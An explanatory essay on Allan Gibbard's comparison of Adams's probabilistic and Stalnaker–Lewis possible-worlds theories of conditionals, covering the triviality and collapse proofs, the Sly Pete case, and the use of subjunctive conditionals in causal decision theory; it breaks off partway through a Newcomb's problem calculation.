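# Allan Gibbard's "Two Recent Theories of Conditionals" and the conditionals used in decision theory

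## Two kinds of "if" and the two theories Gibbard compared

A conditional is a sentence of the form "If A, C", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. English has more than one way to phrase a conditional about the past, and philosophers disagree about whether "if" works the same way in all of them. In "Two Recent Theories of Conditionals", a paper in the 1981 collection *Ifs*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard compared two theories. Ernest Adams explained conditionals through probability, while Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained them through possible worlds. Gibbard argued that each theory is roughly right about a different kind of conditional. The difference matters to decision theory because a person choosing an act has to ask what will happen if she does it, and the answer can depend on which "if" she means.

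### The Oswald pair

The standard examples come from an article that Adams published in 1970:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds should accept the "didn't" sentence, because somebody shot him, and if it wasn't Oswald, it was someone else. Accepting the "hadn't" sentence requires a much more contentious belief, for instance that a second gunman stood ready in case Oswald failed. A person who thinks that Oswald acted alone, with nobody in reserve, accepts the "didn't" sentence and rejects the "hadn't" sentence, and her opinions are consistent.

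Philosophers call the "didn't" sentence an indicative conditional and the "hadn't" sentence a subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual. The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, since people also use these sentences when the antecedent may well be true. For example, a doctor can argue that a patient probably took arsenic because he has the same symptoms he would have if he had taken it.

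Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, points out that the subjunctive is sometimes easier to accept than the indicative. One can be highly confident that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, no one else would have, and not at all confident that if Oswald didn't, no one else did. The idea that the subjunctive is simply a stronger claim, and so takes more evidence to accept, therefore explains only the cases where the indicative is easier to accept.

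### Adams's rule for accepting a conditional

Adams's theory uses the notion of credence. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. Credences obey the rules of probability, so a person's credences in a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must hold, add up to 1. Conditional credence is credence in one thing on the supposition of another:

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

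The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example of this ratio. Someone has credence 0.5 in not-A, 0.4 in A-and-C, and 0.1 in A-and-not-C. To judge C on the supposition that A, she sets aside her 0.5 credence in not-A. Of the remaining 0.5, 0.4 is in A-and-C, so her conditional credence in C given A is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

The link between this ratio and the word "if" goes back to a 1929 footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about "If p, will q?" and both are in doubt about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Adams turned this remark into the rule that a person accepts an indicative conditional "If A, C" to the degree of her conditional credence in C given A. In the Oswald case, let A be "Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy" and C be "someone else did".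 A person who is certain that somebody shot Kennedy has the same credence in A-and-C as in A, so the ratio is 1, however small her credence in A, and she accepts the conditional completely.

Adams's rule differs sharply from the account of "if" in logic textbooks, where "If A, C" means only "not A, or C". Philosophers call this the material conditional. Suppose I am 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer, and I think it only 10% likely that she would decline one. On Adams's rule, my credence in "If Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" is 0.1. My credence in "Either Sue doesn't get the offer, or she declines it" is 0.91, of which 0.9 comes from the probability that she gets no offer. Adams's figure clearly fits how people treat the conditional better.

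The ratio is undefined when P(A) is 0, so a person who is absolutely certain that Oswald did it has no use for the indicative, though she can still wonder what would have happened if he hadn't. The rule also covers only the acceptance of indicative conditionals, not the conditions under which they are true.

### The nearest world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began from the same footnote but looked for truth conditions. He first extended Ramsey's procedure to antecedents that a person already disbelieves. The person adds A to their beliefs, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and sees whether C then holds. This procedure is for deciding whether to believe a conditional, and its result depends on the person's initial beliefs. Stalnaker thought the truth of a conditional should not, in general, depend on them. He therefore replaced the beliefs with a possible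 world, a complete way things might be. "If A, C" is true if C is true in the world where A holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world.

Formally, a selection function takes an antecedent and a starting world and picks out a single world. Stalnaker placed four conditions on it:

1. A is true in the selected world.
2. The function picks the "absurd world", where every contradiction holds, only if A is impossible.
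3. If A is already true in the starting world, the function picks that world itself.
4. The choices fit one consistent ordering of worlds by resemblance to the starting world.

These conditions determine the logic of the conditional but not which world is nearest, which depends partly on context. Stalnaker treated the question of which world is nearest as a separate, pragmatic problem.

In the nearest world to Dallas in 1963 where Oswald doesn't shoot, the motorcade and the bystanders are the same, and the bystanders have the plans they actually had. If none of them meant to shoot the president, Kennedy survives in that world and the subjunctive is false. Its truth doesn't depend on anyone's present evidence about who fired.

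Lewis developed a similar theory in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, but he thought it implausible that there is always exactly one nearest world. Take the supposition that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. A world where both are French and a world where both are Italian may be equally near to ours. Lewis required C to hold in all of the nearest A-worlds. It is then false that they would both have been French, false that they would both have been Italian, and true that they would have been one or the other. He also allowed for cases where there is no nearest world at all. If I were over seven feet tall, how tall would I be? For any height above seven feet there is a smaller one, closer to my actual height. So in its final form Lewis's condition is that some world with A and C is nearer than any world with A and not-C. (If A is impossible, the conditional counts as true by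 default.)

On Stalnaker's theory, whenever A is possible, exactly one of "If A, C" and "If A, not-C" is true, so a person's credences in them add up to 1. On Lewis's theory, both can be false when several worlds tie as the closest in which A is true, so the credences can add up to less than 1.

Stalnaker and Lewis also disagreed about which conditionals such a theory covers. Stalnaker wanted one theory for conditionals in general, and his leading example was an indicative about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons if China entered the Vietnam War. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976), Lewis held that an interpretation much like Stalnaker's is right for counterfactuals but wrong for indicatives. He defended the material conditional for indicatives and explained separately why people assert them as Adams described.

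### Why one theory cannot absorb the other

For a while it seemed that the two theories might be one. Suppose that "If A, C" expresses a proposition, A→C, and that a person's credence in it always equals her conditional credence in C given A. Adams's rule would then need no special explanation, because people would accept conditionals as they accept anything else, to the degree that they think them true. Stalnaker conjectured that his own conditional satisfied this equality. *Intervention and the Probabilities of Indicative Conditionals* records that some philosophers therefore reserve "Adams's thesis" for the claim about assertibility and "Stalnaker's thesis" for the claim that the probability of the conditional equals the conditional probability.

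Lewis proved that no proposition could have the property in general. Gibbard learned of the proof before it was published. According to Gibbard's *Reply to Commentators* (2022), the philosopher William Harper presented both the proof and Stalnaker's idea of using subjunctive conditionals in decision theory after a dinner at a colleague's house.

The proof is short. Assume that P(A→C) = P(C | A) for every set of credences a person might have, and take a person who gives some credence to A-and-C and some to A-and-not-C. By the ordinary rules of probability, her credence in the conditional splits into two parts:

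P(A→C) = P(A→C | C) × P(C) + P(A→C | not-C) × P(not-C).

Now let her learn C. She becomes certain of C, and she remains certain of it on the supposition that A, so her new conditional credence in C given A is 1. By the assumption, her new credence in A→C is also 1. But her new credence in A→C is just her old credence in it given C, so P(A→C | C) = 1. Let her learn not-C instead, and the same reasoning gives P(A→C | not-C) = 0. Put these values into the equation:

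P(A→C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

Since P(A→C) was supposed to equal P(C | A), it follows that P(C | A) = P(C), so supposing A makes no difference to the probability of C. That is absurd. When a fair die is rolled, the probability of a six is 1/6, but the probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. The equality holds only for credences that cannot give positive probability to more than two incompatible possibilities, which is why Lewis spoke of a "triviality result".

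The absurd result comes from applying the rule to the credences a person would have after learning C or not-C. Lewis assumed that if some credences represent a possible state of belief, then so do the credences that result from conditionalizing, which means replacing each credence with its value conditional on what one has learned. He also assumed that "if" expresses the same proposition before and after. A critic might object to the first assumption that C and not-C could hardly both be somebody's total evidence, since a very specific proposition has a very unspecific negation. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted the point and repaired the proof. He divided the possibilities into a finite list of specific bodies of evidence, C, D and so on, only one of which can be true. Learning any item other than C rules C out, so every term of the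 sum is zero except the one for C, and the same absurd equation follows. A further version of the proof covers people who respond to evidence without ever becoming quite certain of it.

Another response to Lewis's proofs is to hold that "if" expresses different propositions relative to different states of belief. Lewis granted that his proofs do not rule this out, and *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (2014) contains models in which a thesis of that kind holds consistently. One can also give up the ordinary rules of probability for conditionals. On an approach that goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false, and a conditional's "probability" is the probability that it is true given that it has a truth value. As Schwarz explains in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, this quantity can match conditional credence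 because it does not obey some of the rules that Lewis's proof depends on. For a related reason, the proof does not affect Adams's own position. Adams called conditional probabilities the probabilities of conditionals, but he did not mean probabilities of truth.

### Gibbard's division

The triviality result rules out one simple way of joining the theories, but their logics overlap. Adams counted an argument as valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion (1 minus the credence) can never exceed the summed uncertainties of its premises. Stalnaker counted an argument as valid if its premises can never all be true while its conclusion is false. Adams's theory covers only simple conditionals, with no "if" inside a larger sentence. Within that range, the two definitions yield the same logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

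Adams's and Stalnaker's theories both reject the inference from "If you strike the match, it will light" to "If you dip the match in water and strike it, it will light". On Adams's theory, conditional credence can be high for the premise and low for the conclusion, because wet matches make up a tiny part of the cases in which you strike one. On Stalnaker's, the match is dry in the nearest world where you strike it, and the nearest world where you wet it first is farther away. These reasons have little to do with each other. Gibbard thought the same was true of the theories' shared logic as a whole, and as far as he could discover, their agreement was little more than a coincidence.

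An example of Lewis's shows that conditional credence can differ from credence in a nearest-world conditional. There are three worlds, each with credence 1/3. A is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3, and the nearest A-world to world 3 is world 2. C is true only in world 2. Conditional credence in C given A is 1/2, because A excludes world 3 and the other two worlds have equal credence. The nearest-world conditional "If A, C" is true in world 2, and also in world 3, because C holds in the A-world nearest to it, so credence in the conditional is 2/3. The values differ because Adams's rule discards the credence in not-A worlds, while the nearest-world theory moves it to the A-worlds that most resemble them.

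Gibbard called conditionals that work roughly as Adams described "epistemic conditionals", and those that work roughly as Stalnaker and Lewis described "nearness conditionals". He argued that English has both, and that among past-tense conditionals, the grammatically subjunctive ones are nearness conditionals and the indicative ones are epistemic. A conditional is subjunctive, in his sense, if it contains a form of "will" (such as "would", its past tense) and the verb in its antecedent shifts toward the past. The subjunctive conditional about Oswald, for example, has "hadn't shot" where one would expect the simple past "didn't shoot". The indicatives "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hasn't shot Kennedy, someone else has" have neither feature. Gibbard conceded that linguists often use "subjunctive" and "indicative" differently.

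By this test, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a past form of "If Oswald doesn't shoot Kennedy, someone else will", not of the sentence with "did". This fits how easily people move from "will" to "would" in ordinary talk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker warns a friend that she will get hurt if she enters an unsafe building. The friend stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker claims to have been right, since the friend would have been hurt if she had entered. The example shows a close tie between "will" and "would", but it is no evidence of a tie between "did" and "would". Gibbard set aside in 1981 the further question of whether "will" conditionals are themselves nearness conditionals.

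The Oswald pair does not by itself establish Gibbard's division. Adams extended his probabilistic account to subjunctives, and Edgington defends a similar view, on which both sentences express conditional probabilities but from different standpoints. The indicative reflects what one now believes about who killed Kennedy. The subjunctive reflects how likely it was, in 1963, that someone else would kill him, supposing that Oswald did not. This view explains the pair as well as Gibbard's division does, with only one kind of "if". To show that indicatives and subjunctives differ more deeply than this, Gibbard needed a case in which speakers with faultless evidence accept opposite indicatives, and he used a poker game on a Mississippi riverboat.

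## The Sly Pete case and whether indicative conditionals can be true

Gibbard tells the story as the employer of two henchmen, Zack and Jack. Sly Pete and Mr. Stone are playing poker, and Pete must now either call, which means matching Stone's bet so that the better hand wins, or fold and give up the pot. Zack sees Stone's hand, which is quite good, and signals its contents to Pete. Jack sees both hands and realizes that Pete's is the losing one. Then everyone has to clear the room. A few minutes later Gibbard receives two notes. Zack has written "If Pete called, he won", and Jack has written "If Pete called, he lost". Gibbard trusts both men but doesn't know who wrote which note. He concludes that Pete folded.

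Both notes are reasonable. Zack knows that Pete knows Stone's hand, and a player like Pete would then call only if his own hand were better. Jack knows that Pete has the worse hand, so Pete would have lost if he had called. Gibbard can infer that if both notes are right, Pete didn't call, because he couldn't have both won and lost.

Some invented numbers show what is going on in Zack's mind. Stone's hand is good, so Zack has credence of only 0.1 that Pete's hand beats it. He thinks that Pete calls with probability 0.95 if his hand wins and 0.01 if it loses (Pete might misread the signal). Then:

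- Zack's credence that Pete called and won is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.
- His credence that Pete called and lost is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
- His credence that Pete called at all is 0.095 + 0.009 = 0.104.

Zack's conditional credence in a win given a call is 0.095/0.104, or about 0.91, so by Adams's rule he accepts "If Pete called, he won". But calling doesn't change the cards, so his credence that Pete would have won if he had called is his credence that Pete held the better hand, which is still 0.1. Zack therefore accepts the indicative and rejects the subjunctive on the same evidence, while Jack rejects both.

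### The argument against truth values

Gibbard's argument has three premises:

1. Neither Zack nor Jack is mistaken about any relevant fact.
2. A person who sincerely asserts a proposition, and has no relevant false belief, asserts something true. So if the notes express propositions, both propositions are true.
3. "If Pete called, he won" and "If Pete called, he lost" cannot both be true, at least if Pete could have called.

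Together these imply that the notes don't both express propositions. Gibbard concluded that an indicative conditional expresses a state of mind, a high conditional credence, and does not in general describe a fact that could make it true. Philosophers call this kind of view expressivism.

On the numbers above, Zack suspects what happened, since his credence that Pete had the losing hand and folded is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. It is hard to find an error in his thinking that could make his note false. Still, Jack saw more than Zack did, and one might say that Zack's note was sensible to write but false. Weirich (2020) replies to Gibbard along these lines in *Defending Truth Values for Indicative Conditionals*, holding that Gibbard counts as acceptable a conditional that there is good reason to reject.

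The philosopher Jonathan Bennett devised a case without this imbalance, and Caleb Perl's *How to Outfox Sly Pete* (2022) retells it in a simpler form. Water from a lake passes through Top Gate into a channel that splits in two. East Gate can block one branch and West Gate the other, and the mechanism never allows all three gates to be open at once. Wesla sees that West Gate is open and reports, "If Top Gate opened, all the water ran westwards." Esther sees that East Gate is open and reports, "If Top Gate opened, all the water ran eastwards." Nothing about the case favors one report over the other, so anyone who calls one false must call both false, even though each woman reasoned correctly from what she saw.

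One can avoid the third premise by treating indicative conditionals as material conditionals. On this reading, "If A, C" means only "not A, or C", so both notes are true because Pete folded. The reader is also right to conclude that Pete didn't call, since the two conditionals are both true exactly when he didn't. But this reading has the faults described earlier, such as making "If Pete called, he turned into a fish" true.

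Williams (2006), in *Conversation and Conditionals*, tries a similar reply within a nearest-world theory. On Williams's account, an indicative is true if C holds in the nearest A-worlds among those the conversation has not ruled out. Wesla's report rules out the worlds where Top Gate opened and some water ran east. Esther's rules out those where it opened and some ran west. Together they rule out every world where Top Gate opened, and on a nearest-world theory a conditional with an impossible antecedent is true by default, so both reports are true. But Perl points out that Esther's conditional is false when Esther says it, because some worlds where Top Gate opened still remain after Wesla's report, and in all of them the water ran west.

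Weirich also argues directly that indicative conditionals have truth values. "All the nuts in the jar are almonds" seems to entail "If I select a nut from the jar, I will select an almond", and whatever a true sentence entails is true. A defender of Adams will deny the entailment, and a variant of Zack's situation shows why. Suppose you are 99% confident that the jar holds only almonds, but you know that I dislike almonds and can see into the jar. The probability that I take a nut is 0.001 if there are only almonds, and 0.9 if there is a cashew, which I would then choose. Your conditional credence that I select an almond, given that I select a nut, is 0.00099/0.00999, or about 0.1. You are therefore nearly certain of the generalization but reject the conditional. This doesn't look like a mistake, as it would be if the entailment held.

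### Whether each speaker expresses a different proposition

Perhaps both notes are true because what "if" means depends on the speaker's evidence, much as what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. The linguist Angelika Kratzer defends such a view. Roughly, Zack's sentence is true if Pete won in all the highest-ranked worlds where Pete called and that fit Zack's evidence. Jack's sentence is about the worlds that fit Jack's evidence, so the two propositions are compatible.

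Gibbard considered this option but objected to its "radical dependence" on the speaker's beliefs. Goldstein stresses in *Sly Pete in Dynamic Semantics* that the reader of the notes doesn't know who wrote which. He therefore doesn't know whose evidence each sentence concerns or which proposition it expresses. Yet he understands both notes perfectly well and learns from them that Pete folded.

Kratzer answers that a hearer can extract the information by presuming that the speaker was entitled to make the assertion. Whoever wrote "If Pete called, he won" must have had good evidence for it, and the hearer can reason from there. Perl objects that if hearers learn by thinking about the speaker's state of mind, then the proposition itself seems to play no part in the explanation, and the expressivist's explanation was right. He also changes the case so that Wesla and Esther have their conditionals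 only by hearsay, from Jane and James. The two reports are compatible when the three gates can't all be open, but they conflict when the gates can all be open, because Wesla's then requires West Gate to be open and East Gate shut, while Esther's requires the reverse. Since Wesla's and Esther's evidence is the same hearsay in both versions, reasoning about their evidence doesn't explain the difference.

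Expressivists also need to explain what the reader should do with Zack's note, beyond explaining when Zack may write it. The reader can't adopt both men's conditional credences, because they conflict. Goldstein models the reader's information as a set of possible worlds, which at first includes worlds where Pete called and won, worlds where he called and lost, and worlds where he folded. Learning "If Pete called, he won" removes the worlds where he called and lost. Learning "If Pete called, he lost" removes the worlds where he called and won. Only the worlds where he folded remain. Goldstein adds that a person accepts an indicative only if she regards its antecedent as possible, so at the end the reader accepts neither conditional, although he has learned something from each. That seems correct. It also means accepting a conditional isn't the same as believing a proposition, since a reader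 who had come to believe two propositions would still believe them at the end.

### Whether Zack knows what he writes

Perl's main objection to expressivism concerns knowledge. It seems right to say that Wesla knows that if Top Gate opened, all the water ran westwards, and that Esther knows that if Top Gate opened, all the water ran eastwards. Wesla could even prove her conditional. She knows how the gates work and that West Gate was open. Supposing that Top Gate opened, she can deduce that East Gate was shut and that all the water ran westwards. If deduction from a supposition can extend knowledge, she knows the conditional.

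If I say that Wesla knows something, however, I am committed to it too. So a person who says that both women know their conditionals has to accept both. On the expressivist's account, this is impossible. The speaker's conditional credences that all the water ran west and that it all ran east can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or lower. A credence of 0.5 is not enough for acceptance. Otherwise one could say of a fair coin that if I flip it, it will land heads, and if I flip it, it will land tails. The expressivist therefore has to predict that it is improper to say that both women know their conditionals, but saying so seems perfectly proper.

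In his *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard accepts that knowledge requires truth but concludes that nobody strictly knows an indicative with a false antecedent, because it has no truth value. People can still be reasonably sure of such a conditional and properly assert it. Gibbard also describes an omniscient observer of the poker game who knows that Pete folded, and so has no view on whether, if Pete called, he won. For Gibbard, full truth means fitting a completely specific way things could be, and no such way settles that question.

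This answer is consistent, but Perl had anticipated part of it. People who know all the facts about the dam won't assert either conditional, which is some reason to think that the conditionals lack truth values. But the same people are willing to say that Wesla and Esther each know their own conditional, and a lack of truth values doesn't explain that. Gibbard allows a weaker notion of truth, in which someone who agrees with Zack can say that Zack wrote something true. But a person can't agree with both henchmen, so the weaker notion doesn't cover statements that credit both of them.

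### Stand-offs with "would"

If such a stand-off shows that a conditional lacks a truth value, it matters whether stand-offs can also arise with subjunctive conditionals. Swanson argues in *Subjunctive Biscuit and Stand-Off Conditionals* that they can. In his example, six siblings know that their parents may go to London, and that if they go, they will take Al, Bert, Carl and exactly one of Dawn, Eve and Fran. The three sisters go in to talk to their parents. Al sees Fran leave, hears another sister leave, and then hears the parents tell the remaining sister that they will take her, so he knows that they chose Dawn or Eve. Bert hears one sister leave, then sees Eve leave, and hears the same promise, so he knows that they chose Dawn or Fran. Later, Al talks about how much he wants to go to London and what they would see there, and adds that if Dawn weren't with them, Eve would be. Bert says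 the same about the trip, but adds that if Dawn weren't with them, Fran would be. Neither has any relevant false belief.

In another version, about the past, a year goes by and nobody travels. Al wishes they had gone, and says that if Dawn hadn't been the sister with them, Eve would have been. Bert says it would have been Fran.

These examples cast doubt on Gibbard's claim that grammar separates his two kinds of conditional. Al and Bert use "would", but they seem to be reporting what their evidence supports on a supposition. Swanson allows that epistemic and nearness conditionals may differ in meaning, but argues that grammar doesn't reliably mark the difference, since talk of wishes and wants puts almost any conditional into the subjunctive. One can accept this and keep the two theories, because Zack's two credences on the riverboat, 0.91 and 0.1, are different whatever verb forms English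 uses for them. But one can't easily maintain that stand-offs deprive indicatives of truth values while every subjunctive has one.

### Jackson's puzzle about evidence

According to Schwarz's *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*, Frank Jackson noticed that the Sly Pete case raises a problem about evidence as well as truth. The information that Pete knows Stone's hand seems to strongly support "If Pete called, he won", while the information that Stone has the better hand seems to strongly support its negation. Neither makes the other very improbable. If "strongly supports" means "makes highly probable", these three judgments are inconsistent.

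Schwarz gives a cleaner version with two fair coins, tossed independently. Consider the conditional "If the first coin landed heads, the coins match." Learning that the coins match seems to support it strongly. Learning that the second coin landed tails seems to support its negation strongly, because if the first landed heads, they don't match. Suppose that each piece of evidence gives a probability above 0.8 to what it supports. The contradiction follows in four steps:

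1. The coins match with probability 1/2. Given a match, the conditional is false with probability below 0.2. So the probability of a match with the conditional false is below 0.1.
2. The second coin lands tails with probability 1/2. Given that, the conditional is true with probability below 0.2. So the probability of tails on the second coin with the conditional true is below 0.1.
3. If both coins land tails, the coins match and the second is tails. Either the conditional is false, and the case falls under step 1, or it is true, and the case falls under step 2. So the probability of two tails is below 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
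4. But the probability of two tails is 1/4.

This proof uses only two judgments about support that almost everyone shares, and the assumption that the conditional is a proposition with a probability of being true. Unlike Lewis's proof, it doesn't assume that the probability of a conditional equals a conditional probability. Schwarz concludes that we can't trust our judgments about how well evidence supports a conditional, and so can't trust our judgments of how probable conditionals are. Adams and Gibbard can instead say that people judge both cases correctly, since the conditional credence in a match is 1 given heads on the first coin and a match, and 0 given heads on the first coin and tails on the second. On their view, the proof shows only that these numbers aren't probabilities of truth.

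### The collapse proof

Gibbard's other argument in the 1981 paper concerns conditionals inside conditionals. "If Smith attends, then if Jones attends, there will be a quorum" seems to mean the same as "If Smith and Jones attend, there will be a quorum." Gibbard showed that anyone who accepts this equivalence in general, along with two modest principles, must treat "if" as the material conditional.

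Write A → C for the indicative and A ⊃ C for "not A, or C". Gibbard stated three assumptions:

- **Import-export:** A → (B → C) is equivalent to (A and B) → C.
- **Strength:** A → C entails A ⊃ C. In other words, a conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent isn't true.
- **Entailment:** if A logically entails C, then A → C is a logical truth.

Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020), in *Gibbardian Collapse and Trivalent Conditionals*, identify two more that he left unstated:

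- **Substitution:** replacing an antecedent with an equivalent one gives an equivalent conditional.
- **Classical behavior:** A ⊃ C obeys the ordinary laws of logic.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. (A ⊃ C) → (A → C) is equivalent to ((A ⊃ C) and A) → C, by import-export.
2. "(A ⊃ C) and A" is equivalent to "A and C", by classical behavior.
3. So the conditional in line 1 is equivalent to (A and C) → C, by substitution.
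4. "A and C" entails C, so (A and C) → C is a logical truth, by entailment.
5. So (A ⊃ C) → (A → C) is a logical truth, from lines 3 and 4.
6. So (A ⊃ C) ⊃ (A → C) is a logical truth, by strength.
7. So A ⊃ C entails A → C, by classical behavior.

Strength gives the entailment in the other direction, so the two conditionals are equivalent. Gibbard concluded that indicatives are material conditionals if they express propositions and embed in the natural way.

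Khoo and Mandelkern (2018), in *Triviality results and the relationship between logical and natural languages*, give an example that makes the material reading hard to accept. Rabbits aren't rodents, so it is not the case that if Patch is a rabbit, she is a rodent. On the material reading, that denial entails that Patch is a rabbit. Defenders of the material conditional often say that some true conditionals are merely odd to assert, but this doesn't help here, because the denial is plainly true and entails nothing about Patch.

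### Which assumption to give up

Stalnaker and Lewis had rejected import-export before Gibbard wrote. On Stalnaker's theory, "If A, then if B, C" concerns the B-world nearest to the nearest A-world, which need not be the nearest world where A and B both hold. But import-export sounds right for indicatives, so other philosophers have tried to keep it.

Kratzer denied that "if" connects two sentences. On her theory, an if-clause restricts the worlds that a word like "must" ranges over, and where no such word appears, there is a silent one. But the philosopher Justin Khoo showed that the proof can be restated for the propositions that conditionals express, whatever their grammar. Kratzer's theory escapes the proof because it violates strength. In "If A, then if B, C", the outer if-clause restricts the inner conditional to A-worlds. When the inner conditional stands alone, it ranges over more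 worlds, so "If B, C" may be false even when "A" and "If A, then if B, C" are both true. This kind of inference fails only when the conditional contains another modal or conditional, which explains why it seems valid in ordinary cases. Yet giving up strength may not be enough to avoid the collapse. According to Khoo and Mandelkern, Branden Fitelson has since derived a very similar one without assuming strength, from weak background principles and a version of import-export restricted to logical truths.

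Three-valued theories, which follow de Finetti in treating a conditional with a false antecedent as neither true nor false, keep import-export and strength. If the antecedent is true, the conditional has the truth value of its consequent. On these theories both riverboat notes lack a truth value because Pete folded, which is close to what Gibbard says about them. The theories differ over antecedents that are themselves neither true nor false, and Égré and colleagues show that this choice matters. They count an argument as valid if it never leads from premises that aren't false to a false conclusion. De Finetti treated an antecedent that is neither true nor false like a false one. Substitution and classical behavior then fail, but A → C and A ⊃ C still entail each other, although one can't always replace the other in a longer sentence. William Cooper and John Cantwell treated such an antecedent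 like a true one. Their conditional violates the entailment assumption. It does not collapse into A ⊃ C, because if A is neither true nor false and C is false, then A → C is false while A ⊃ C is not.

Khoo and Mandelkern think the proof fails because import-export is false, and they explain why it sounds right. The words "if B, C" may express one proposition on their own and another inside "If A, ...". In that case, the English sentences "If A, then if B, C" and "If A and B, C" can always be equivalent, even though the principle used in the proof, which concerns a fixed proposition, is false. To test this, they hold the inner proposition fixed. Bob is confused about the weather and almost never has his umbrella when it rains. Joe says, "If Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining", which is probably false. Sue says, "If it's raining, then what Joe said is true." Sue's claim is not a logical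 truth, but import-export makes it equivalent to "If it's raining and Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining", which is a logical truth.

*If P, Then P!* (Mandelkern 2021) gives a further reason to reject import-export by showing that it conflicts with the truism "If p, then p" unless "if" is the material conditional. The proof uses the inference Gibbard made on the riverboat, from "If p, q" and "If p, not q" to "not p". It also uses the principle that if "If p, then p" is a logical truth and p entails q, then "If p, then q" is a logical truth too. Let X be the claim that q is true and "If p, q" is not. X entails that "If p, q" is not true, so "If X, then not (if p, q)" is a logical truth. By import-export, "If X, then if p, q" is equivalent to "If X and p, then q", which is also a logical truth because q is part of X. The riverboat inference then yields "not X". So "If p, q" is true whenever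 q is true, and "London is in England" entails "If Paddington Station is in France, London is in England." If X is instead the claim that p is false and "If p, q" is not true, the same reasoning shows that "If p, q" is true whenever p is false.

Mandelkern finds English counterexamples to import-export for subjunctives. For indicatives, there seem to be none unless one uses a device like "what Joe said". A defender of Gibbard's division could take this difference as one more sign that there are two kinds of "if". Mandelkern instead gives both conditionals a nearest-world meaning and adds a presupposition to the indicative that the nearest world where the antecedent holds is among those the context leaves open.

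## Why Gibbard and Harper's expected utility uses subjunctive conditionals

Expected utility is a way of rating an act whose results are uncertain. One lists the states of the world that affect the results, assigns a number to how good the act would be in each state, and averages the numbers, giving more weight to the states one thinks more likely. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper distinguished two ways of choosing the weights, which match Zack's two credences about Pete's calling.

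### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey, in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, used conditional credences as the weights:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A and S).

Here A is an act, and S ranges over a list of states, exactly one of which obtains. P(S | A) is the agent's conditional credence in S given A. D(A and S) measures how desirable it would be to do A in state S, and Σ adds up the products for all the states. V(A) is the act's evidential expected utility. Gibbard also calls it "auspiciousness", because it measures how good the news that one does A would be.

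Gibbard and Harper defended a different formula:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(A and S).

"A □→ S" is the subjunctive conditional "If I were to do A, S would obtain", and P(A □→ S) is the agent's credence in it. U(A) is the act's counterfactual expected utility, which Gibbard later preferred to call "instrumental expected utility". Causal decision theory is the usual name for the view that one should maximize U(A).

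Stalnaker proposed using subjunctive conditionals to calculate expected utility in a May 1972 letter to Lewis, later printed in *Ifs* as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He reasoned that a deliberating person compares what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another. Her credence in a state conditional on an act can differ from her credence that the state would hold if she did the act, because an act can be evidence for a state without helping to cause it. Gibbard writes in his *Reply to Commentators* that he and Harper buried their credit to Stalnaker in a footnote and have regretted it ever since.

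"Two Recent Theories of Conditionals" (1981) traces the difference between evidential and counterfactual expected utility to two kinds of "if". On Adams's rule, P(S | A) measures how far someone accepts the indicative conditional "if A, then S". Evidential expected utility therefore in effect weights outcomes by epistemic conditionals, while counterfactual expected utility weights them by nearness conditionals.

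The two values can differ greatly. Suppose a win is worth 100 to Pete, a loss −100 and folding 0. Zack's conditional credence in a win given a call is about 0.913, so he should give Pete's calling an evidential value of 0.913 × 100 + 0.087 × (−100), or about +83. His credence that Pete would win if he called is 0.1, which gives a counterfactual value of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80. A friend of Pete's with Zack's evidence would be glad to hear that Pete had called, since that would mean he held good cards. But if she had to play the hand for him without seeing his cards, she should fold.

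Zack is judging another person's act, so this is not yet an objection to evidential decision theory. Pete's calling is evidence about the cards only because Pete knows the cards when he chooses. If Zack took over the hand, his own decision to call would not be evidence about the cards, so his conditional credence in a win would be 0.1 and both formulas would give −80. The formulas can disagree about a person's own choice only if her act is evidence about something she can't affect. Fusco gives an everyday example in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. Seeing a therapist is evidence of anxiety but doesn't cause it, so it would be odd to stay away for fear of being anxious.

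### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected her to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the agent's credence that the million is there is 0.5.

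Given that she takes one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.9. Given that she takes both, it is 0.1. With values in dollars, the evidential expected utilities are:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000.
- Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

But her choice can't move the money. According to Gibbard and Harper, the million would be there if she took one box exactly if it would be there if she took both, so her credence in each of these subjunctives is 0.5. The counterfactual expected utilities are:

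- One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.
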